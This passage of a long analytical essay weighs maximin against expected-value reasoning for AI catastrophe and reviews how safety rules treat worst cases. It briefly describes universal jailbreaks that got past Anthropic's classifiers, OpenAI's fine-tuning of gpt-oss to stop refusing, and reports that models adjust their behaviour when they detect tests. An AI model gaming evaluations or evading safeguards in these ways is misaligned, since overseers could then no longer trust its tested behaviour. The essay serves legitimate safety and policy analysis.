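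A reader who defended Matthews replied to Carey that the point was about the effect of a donation, and he was right to separate this from the chance of an AI disaster. A person could think a disaster 50% likely and still believe that $1,000 will do nothing to prevent it. But a very small effect is not always a Pascal's Mugging. Suppose that $1 billion of safety research would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each $1,000 would then lower it by 1 in 100 million, which is worth 80 lives in expectation even if only people now alive count. Carey quoted an estimate that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1-in-100,000 and a 1-in-10-million chance of changing the result, yet people don't usually treat those odds as a reason not to volunteer. The assumed effect of $1 billion may be far too optimistic, but critics can use evidence to dispute it.

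The mathematician Timothy Gowers used a similar calculation in 2026, after Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute but did not share his level of concern. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This calculation does not assume 10⁵² future people or use maximin.

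### When the probabilities are large

It is harder to dismiss concern about AI risk as reasoning from remote possibilities now that so many people in the field give high estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports the figure but is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. Since Hubinger's estimate does not describe a remote possibility, a reader who sides with Franzen has to disagree with the forecast itself.

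Later that month the psychologist Steven Pinker began a long public exchange with Alexander. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepts that the dangers of AI are real but warns that "doomerism may be counterproductive". Alexander puts the odds of AI killing everyone at 25–30%. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a commentary written in Rand's voice, Pinker dismissed this estimate as "moods with decimal points".

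Pinker's phrase resembles Matthews's complaint about invented numbers, and it could encourage the same mistake. If Alexander's figure has no basis, nobody should rely on it, but that doesn't show that the risk is small. The probability might be unknown, and Cass Sunstein thought strong precautions could be reasonable in that situation. Anyone who concludes that the danger is remote because "the number is only a mood" also needs a forecast, and a reason to think it has a better basis than Alexander's.

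Pinker gives reasons for a lower forecast. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes Pinker's argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. On this view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability. He recalls Pinker's doubts in 2022 and 2023, when AI systems still failed at questions a child could answer. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. This progress is a strong reason to distrust forecasts that AI is about to stop improving, but it is weaker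 evidence about what goals a more capable AI would have.

The two men disagree about the forecast, but Robbins notes that both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and that neither wants to ban it.

### Yudkowsky's forecast and his security mindset

Yudkowsky has done more than anyone to bring the security mindset into discussions of AI, and he is also one of the field's most pessimistic forecasters. This makes it easy to assume that the security mindset and pessimism about AI are the same thing.

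He gives the forecast in a statement he wrote with five others. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) concludes that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They argue that progress will not stop at human level, that a superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that such an AI would be lethal. They also think that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. None of this involves a tiny probability or requires maximin. Someone who accepted their forecast and chose by expected value would have ample reason to want the work stopped.

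The security mindset appears in these arguments as a view about how to test ideas. On a podcast in 2023, Yudkowsky said that "any fool can build a crypto-system that they think will work", and that the field finds out who its experts are by watching who can break things. He hoped that some of those people would turn to AI. In one of his dialogues, a security-minded character reasons about probabilities rather than the worst case. She declines to help a careless project make small improvements because she thinks the project is so unlikely to succeed that her help would be wasted.

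The two halves of Yudkowsky's position affect each other, since the flaws people find in proposals for safe AI are part of his evidence that disaster is likely. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, thought Yudkowsky had made a mistake here. Yudkowsky had said on the podcast that someone building a rocket for the first time will surely be wrong about something, but that it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel.

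If Yudkowsky meant that optimists should expect unpleasant surprises, Pope accepted the logic. But if Yudkowsky meant that his own mistakes would probably make the problem even harder, Pope thought the logic failed. Yudkowsky is the outside critic who says that the rocket will explode, not the engineer, and a critic who turns out to be wrong about rockets should become more hopeful.

The arithmetic supports Pope on the second reading. If learning that an argument is right would raise someone's forecast of disaster, learning that it is wrong must lower it. Suppose someone thinks disaster is 95% likely, is 80% sure of one of their arguments, and thinks disaster is 99% likely if that argument is right. They must then think disaster is only 79% likely if it is wrong, because 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 79% = 95%.

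How high the forecast needs to be depends on who has to act on it. The reader who challenged Colbourn advised him to argue for a risk above 10%, which is much easier to defend and, the reader thought, has the same practical implications. Colbourn disagreed, saying that the heads of AI companies seem content with a 10% risk, gambling 800 million lives in expectation for a 90% chance of utopia, but that at a 90% risk, building AGI becomes suicide for them as well. His argument is reasonable for people who think mainly of themselves. But for a government that counts every citizen's life, 10% is already an enormous risk, and an argument that depends on 90% gives sceptics an excuse to dismiss it.

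### "Maximin is a bad rule, so worst-case demands are unreasonable"

Critics of the security mindset can make the opposite mistake, and condemn an engineering standard because a decision rule with a similar name gives bad advice:

1. Maximin is a bad rule for making choices.
2. The only reason to require good behaviour on the worst input is that one follows maximin.
3. So the requirement is unreasonable.

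Harsanyi's example of a New Yorker who, under worst-case reasoning, must refuse a good job because her plane might crash strongly supports the first premise, that such reasoning is a bad way to make decisions. The premise that worst-case reasoning is the only reason to want worst-case robustness is false wherever an attacker can turn a rare failure into a frequent one, since people who weigh probabilities will then want robustness too. It is close to true when nobody is looking for the failure, the harm is modest and prevention is expensive. For example, a company would need something like worst-case reasoning to justify the cost of an app that never mislabels a holiday photograph.

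Rejecting extreme caution may increase the need for robust systems. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio writes that if everyone in the world could agree to apply the precautionary principle, nobody would run an experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AGI, and solving the problem of controlling one would not be absolutely necessary. He doesn't expect billions of people and their many governments and companies to agree. If they run such experiments, their safety depends on how the systems behave.

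Pope had an argument against the security mindset that does not use maximin, although his criticism, published in reply to Yudkowsky's podcast, can look like a case of the same inference. He called the mindset "a terrible approach for raising human children to have good values" and imagined a parenting manual on "How to Provably Ensure your Children Have Exactly the Goals You Intend". The joke alone would show only that demanding proof is absurd in family life, but his other argument is much better.

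Pope began with the difference an adversary makes. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks on a computer will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to use the remaining 1%. But a training technique that produces an AI with decent values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because nothing in the training process will adapt to defeat it. He considered such a technique very close to a full solution.

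He accepted that some users try to trick a model once it is in use, but he did not think a well-behaved AI has to resist every possible trick. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, and people don't conclude that all humans have bad values. He would instead judge someone by whether they steer towards such situations or away from them. An AI that knew it could be fooled, and didn't want to be, would take steps to protect itself. He expected that to be far easier to achieve than perfect resistance.

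A misaligned AI would be an adversary, but Pope argued that it doesn't exist while developers are deciding how to train it, so it cannot sabotage their work. He therefore wanted them to concentrate on not creating a hostile intelligence. He noted that Yudkowsky wants this too but thinks it is much harder.

### Whether there is an adversary

One reader replied that Pope had overlooked the intelligence in artificial intelligence. The reader wrote that the system doesn't respond intelligently to what engineers do in ordinary software engineering, but it does in security, and an AI also thinks. Pope answered that the laws governing training don't respond intelligently, even if the resulting AI may. The reader accepted this. Training searches for a program that scores well on a given measure, so developers need to ask beforehand whether they want something that pursues that measure. The reader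 thought that most measures would lead to the wrong kind of AI, and that choosing a good one takes a security mindset.

So they agreed that training is neutral and that a misaligned AI would be an enemy. They still disagreed about how many of the ways of training an AI give bad results, which is the quantity Shlegeris said matters.

Later events have weakened one part of Pope's argument. He was writing about ChatGPT and GPT-4, and thought that attempts to break a model's rules came from its users, not from the model. But Christiano says current models adjust their behaviour when they notice a test. Developers have to outwit such a model even before they release it, although adjusting behaviour to suit an evaluator is very different from plotting against one.

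A technique with Pope's 99% success rate can be excellent engineering and still be too risky to use, even with no adversary. If developers used it to train 100 powerful systems, and the failures were independent, there would be only a 37% chance that every system turned out well. If a single failure meant extinction, using the technique once would kill 80 million people in expectation.

### Whether anyone can give a guarantee

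Pope separately claimed that resistance to every level of hostile intelligence is "probably impossible". This could be true whether or not an adversary exists. The table shows what someone who weighs probabilities might do in each case.

| | A guarantee is possible | No guarantee is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Something is searching for failures | Insist on the guarantee if a failure would do serious harm | Limit what a failure could damage, or don't use the system |
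| Nothing is searching for failures | Pay for the guarantee if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents | Estimate how often the system will fail and decide whether that is acceptable |

People can disagree about what counts as a guarantee. A reader of Christiano's research post set out a ladder of standards. At the bottom, developers are satisfied once they can tell a story about how their method works. Higher up, they require that failure not be the most likely outcome, or that they can find no plausible way for the method to fail. At the top, they require a written argument that it won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true. Christiano placed himself at the standard of finding no plausible way for the method to fail. He saw the written argument as a further step, and expected researchers to shift from theory to experiments as they moved up the ladder.

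Another reader asked Christiano why the history of cryptography didn't make him more pessimistic, given how often experts have overlooked something in their proofs. He replied that for almost any practical system that is supposedly provably secure, someone with his background could quickly describe an attack that the proof doesn't rule out. He doubted that people expect such proofs to cover everything. By that standard, a guarantee for AI needs to cover only the attacks in a stated threat model, which makes it easier to achieve but less reassuring.

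He also admitted that worst-case demands are sometimes hopeless. He said that if someone asked him for a bridge that would not fall down even in the worst case, he would first wonder why that should be possible. A heavy enough load will break any bridge. He felt differently about an AI that searches for ways to kill people, because somebody has to build it that way, even if by accident.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, as *Superintelligence ban* records. Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. If nobody can, requiring proof amounts to a permanent ban, and Ball is right to want supporters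 of the requirement to admit this.

A requirement can be reasonable even if nobody can meet it. A museum that can't find a good enough lock for its most valuable painting may decide to keep the painting somewhere else. Whether people should give up superintelligence or accept a weaker standard of evidence depends on what they would lose by waiting and how likely they think disaster is. In a debate that Liron Shapira hosted, Ball said he suspected that none of the big AI companies would release a model that seemed likely to threaten the US government. That is a forecast about companies, and someone could reject it while agreeing with everything he said about proof.

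## What current AI safety rules and proposals actually demand

Dean Ball's question about superintelligence, how anyone could prove it safe without first building it, is about the burden of proof. That is one of four things to ask about any rule that is supposed to guard against disaster:

- Does it set a standard for a system or a rule for a decision?
- What does "worst" range over?
- Does anybody have to estimate probabilities?
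- Who has to show what before someone may act?

A rule that uses the words "worst case" doesn't necessarily set a robustness standard or require maximin reasoning. For example, US regulations once required a "worst case analysis" of some government projects without doing either.

### A worst-case rule that asked for probabilities

The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a rule for cases where an agency could not get essential information, or could get it only at exorbitant cost. The agency had to weigh the need for the action against the risk and severity of possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to analyse the worst case and say how likely that case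 was (quoted in Federal Register, 1986).

"Worst" here referred to the effects a project might have. Someone following maximin would ignore the probability, but the rule let the agency judge how much weight to give the worst case.

In 1983 the Council proposed requiring agencies to analyse only "reasonably foreseeable" effects in this way. Yost, a former general counsel of the Council, objected in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* that extremely unlikely harms would then escape analysis. The Council withdrew the proposal the next year. The dispute resembles the one over Gardiner's requirement that a worst case be realistic.

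The Council stopped requiring worst-case analysis in 1986, saying that such analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the new rule, an agency had to state that information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods. The agency still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "pure conjecture". The Council also removed the duty to weigh need against risk while preparing the statement, because it thought agencies should do this later, when making the decision.

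Some critics suspected that agencies disliked worst-case analysis because they didn't want to admit the harm their favourite projects might do. The Council replied that the new approach was less sensational but more careful, and that it would not let reluctant agencies avoid disclosing possible harm. The old worst-case rule had required some indication of probability. Other people asked the Council to make agencies state how probable each effect was under the new rule, but it only encouraged them to do so where the figures were fairly reliable.

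The Supreme Court then considered whether the Act itself required worst-case analysis. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, near the winter range of a large herd of mule deer. The state's game department thought the herd could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated 15%. An appeals court held that the Service had to analyse the worst case if it couldn't get enough information to assess the harm.

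In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the Act prescribes a process, not a result. Once the Service had adequately studied the effects, it could lawfully have approved the resort even if that meant losing the entire deer herd. The Court wrote that the Act prohibits "uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action". An agency therefore had to show that it had looked for harm, but not that its project was safe. Similarly, a law that only made AI companies publish their worst-case scenarios would not require them to show that their systems were safe.

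*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* notes the irony that, while the Court was preparing its opinion, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef off Alaska and spilled over ten million gallons of oil, which overwhelmed the clean-up. A worst-case analysis might have shown people how large a spill to prepare for, though it would not have kept the ship off the reef.

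Neither the 1978 rule nor its replacement is in force today. The Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking* lists both among the regulations the Council has rescinded, and the January 2026 final rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, covers every version of those regulations.

### Catastrophes in cost-benefit analysis

US agencies usually have to compare costs and benefits when they write a major regulation. Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, explains how. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) argued that the circular should explicitly cover catastrophic risks. It noted that no public federal analysis had tried to estimate the value of regulating misaligned or hostile AI.

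He considered basing the guidance on maximin or another precautionary rule but rejected the idea. In his example, a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem that would affect millions of people. Maximin requires the regulator to refuse the drug, even though the expected number of people harmed is only 50 if the problem would harm 5 million.

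A defender of precaution could ignore any danger below some threshold of plausibility. Phillips-Robins answers that the right threshold depends on the danger. A 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable even if a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. He argues that anyone who has the numbers to set these thresholds might as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis.

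But he didn't trust the numbers on their own. Many kinds of disaster have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme events are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Share prices have fat tails too. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the main US share index was 50.3%, while the expected largest rise under a bell curve with the same average and spread was about 16%. An analyst who assumes the wrong curve can badly underestimate the chance of a catastrophe.

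Very large stakes cause a different problem, because a regulation's estimated value can then depend on a tiny probability that nobody can check. Phillips-Robins cites a minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. On that figure, a regulation that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $600 million. He suggests being more suspicious of such results the larger they are, because a claim that a policy will save billions of lives may mean the evaluation has gone wrong. He would therefore require agencies to support the calculation with a plausible argument in words. This check is useful, though officials could also use it to reject any calculation they disliked.

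The Office published a draft revision of the circular in April 2023. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, welcomed a footnote that encouraged analysts to consider whether a catastrophic risk would impose costs on future generations. It asked the Office to make clear that agencies should count even very unlikely catastrophes.

The bigger dispute was over attitudes to risk. The 2003 circular assumed *risk neutrality* by default, which means valuing a risk at its expected cost. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the final revision told agencies to assume instead that people dislike risk. They were to replace an uncertain outcome with its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that people would value equally. The calculation used a figure of 1.4 for how fast an extra dollar loses value as someone gets richer. With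 that figure, the standard formula for the value of having *c* dollars is, apart from a scaling factor,

$$u(c) = -\,c^{-0.4}$$

The table applies this formula to a person who has $50,000.

| Risk | Worth paying to remove it, if risk-neutral | Worth paying under the 2023 formula | Worth paying under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing $40,000 | $400 | about $1,110 | anything up to $40,000 |
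| 0.1% chance of losing $40,000 | $40 | about $113 | anything up to $40,000 |

The formula is more cautious than risk neutrality, but it still depends on the probability. It behaves like maximin only when someone could lose everything. If the person faces a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, removing the risk is worth about $9 to her when ruin would leave her with $1, about $60 when it would leave her with one cent, and all she has when it would leave her with nothing.

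Phillips-Robins describes the same difficulty for society as a whole. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, fat tails make the expected cost of climate change infinite, which implies that society should spend almost all its income to prevent a catastrophe. Phillips-Robins replies that extinction cannot be infinitely bad, since people accept some risk of death for the sake of other things. He concedes that the answer then depends heavily on the limit the analyst sets on how bad extinction can be.

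In *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, Dudley (2025) objected to any departure from risk neutrality. Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, expected the change to produce precautionary policies that did more harm than good. Her best argument is that it would count caution twice. Analysts often deliberately overstate the danger when they assess chemical risks. If they doubled their estimate at each of three steps, the result would be eight times too high, and a formula that assumes people dislike risk would add more caution. Her argument that disliking risk is a bias that leads to irrational choices is weaker. The person in the table would have good reason to insure herself, because her last $10,000 has to pay for food and rent.

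Dudley also warned that a circular that people saw as partisan would not last. The revised version applied to proposed regulations from March 2024. In January 2025 the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed the Office to bring back the 2003 version, which it did the next month. Risk neutrality is the default again, so an agency that writes a major AI regulation under the circular starts from expected value.

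### Anthropic's precaution

AI companies have also written rules for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections once a model has certain dangerous capabilities. One such capability is being able to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In May 2025, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections its policy requires above that threshold. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the protections because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

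The policy therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weaker protections, and nobody has to estimate how likely a weapons attack is. This made the decision precautionary, but it did not follow maximin, because Anthropic released the model even though someone might still get past the protections and cause a disaster. A company that followed maximin would have withheld the model unless it thought withholding it could end just as badly.

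Expected-value reasoning can support the same decision. Suppose leaving the protections off a dangerous model would be 1,000 times as bad as putting them on a harmless one. The protections are then worthwhile if the model has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous.

The policy requires the protections themselves to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse. The worst case here is the worst that attackers might try within a threat model. Anthropic concentrated on *universal jailbreaks*, methods of getting a model to answer a whole series of forbidden questions. It did not aim to stop someone extracting a single fact that is easy to find elsewhere. Its standard for protecting the model against theft also excluded some of the most capable attackers, such as state programmes that target the company specifically.

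Tests of an early version of Anthropic's filters show how an average can differ from a worst case. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, reports that 86% of 10,000 computer-generated attacks on a model worked without the filters and 4.4% worked with them. The company then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them using a universal jailbreak.

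By the strictest standard, the filters had failed. Anthropic responded by combining them with monitoring and improving them as people found new attacks. This can work for a model that runs on the company's own computers, where engineers can fix a weakness after the first few people exploit it. It is less reassuring if the first successful attack could contribute to a weapon. Anthropic also wrote the policy, ran the assessment and decided whether it had met its own standard, which raises the question of who checks the proof.

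### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A company cannot repair a model in this way after publishing its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can then download the model, retrain it and run it without filters. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it was about to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested the model.

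They acted as a skilled, well-equipped attacker would. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology they let it browse the web, and for hacking they had it practise on puzzles from security competitions. They called this *malicious fine-tuning* and compared the resulting model with others on tests of dangerous capabilities.

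The retrained model did worse than o3, whose weights OpenAI had kept private and which it had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with models that anyone could already download, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the state of the art by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the gpt-oss weights.

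"Worst case" in the paper's title means the most that a capable attacker could get out of the model, not the worst thing that could happen in the world. The tests didn't measure how many people would try to misuse the model or how much harm they would do. OpenAI considered how much the model would add to what attackers already had. Had it chosen by maximin, it would have considered only whether a disaster remained possible.

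As with the attacks on image classifiers, a failed attempt does not show that a better one would also fail. OpenAI's researchers found a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, and future attackers will have better methods and cheaper computers. The gap between the retrained model and o3 gave the company some margin for such improvements, but nobody could withdraw the weights if the margin proved too small.

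Comparing each new model with existing ones can also let the danger grow unnoticed. If every release added 5% to the most dangerous capability available, no single release would look important, but 15 releases would more than double that capability. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's "High" level guards against this, as long as the company doesn't raise the limit as models improve.

### Proposals from late 2026

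By late 2026 the leaders of both companies were asking for rules that would bind their competitors too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require companies building the most capable models to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators on site. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

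Anthropic had already been circulating a different bill in Congress, and its text leaked in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the government showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, suggested that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026).

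| Proposal | Standard or decision rule | What "worst" ranges over | Probabilities | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Mainly procedures for deciding about training and use | Harms that a model or its training could cause | Needed to judge which training is risky, but not for the waiting period | Companies must assess and submit to tests; the government decides whether to block |
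| Leaked bill | A decision rule for a court | Catastrophes that are about to happen | Implied by the word "risk" | The government |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | A decision rule that relies on a standard for safeguards | Whatever the safeguards have to withstand | Depends on what "adequate" means | Companies |

None of these is maximin, since each would allow powerful AI in some circumstances without requiring that disaster be impossible. The most important difference between them is who has to prove what. Suppose everybody agrees that a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company cannot release the model if it must show that the chance is below 1%, but it can if the government must show that a catastrophe is more likely than not. For any agreed probability between 1% and 50%, the outcome depends on the burden of proof.

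The leaked bill might be less permissive than that, because a court could decide that a 10% chance of catastrophe is itself a catastrophic risk. "Imminent" is harder to satisfy, because in a takeover of the kind Paul Christiano describes, a court might not see that disaster was imminent until it was too late to stop it. But a demanding standard also addresses Bruce Schneier's complaint about worst-case thinking, because it keeps officials from blocking a product by inventing a frightening story about it.

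Safety advocates said the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress and complained that it would not require evaluators to have a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Amodei's November outline met the opposite objection. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Companies that propose their own regulation deserve this suspicion, and testing requirements may burden small firms more than Anthropic. But a rule that benefits Anthropic could still reduce the risk, so critics also need to show that the tests would be useless or cost too much.

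The limits that Altman and Brockman want require a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

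Kaplan's objection is about the worst-case robustness of the rule itself. A measure may track capability well until companies start looking for ways to build stronger models without reaching the limit. Like the company with the invoice programs, a regulator would have to assume that someone is searching for cases where the measure is wrong.

Altman and Brockman also have to explain what counts as an adequate safeguard. They could require safeguards to withstand every attack in a stated threat model, or require expected harm to stay below some figure. Ball's question applies either way, so a limit could become a permanent ban. Altman and Brockman seem willing to accept that, since they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.
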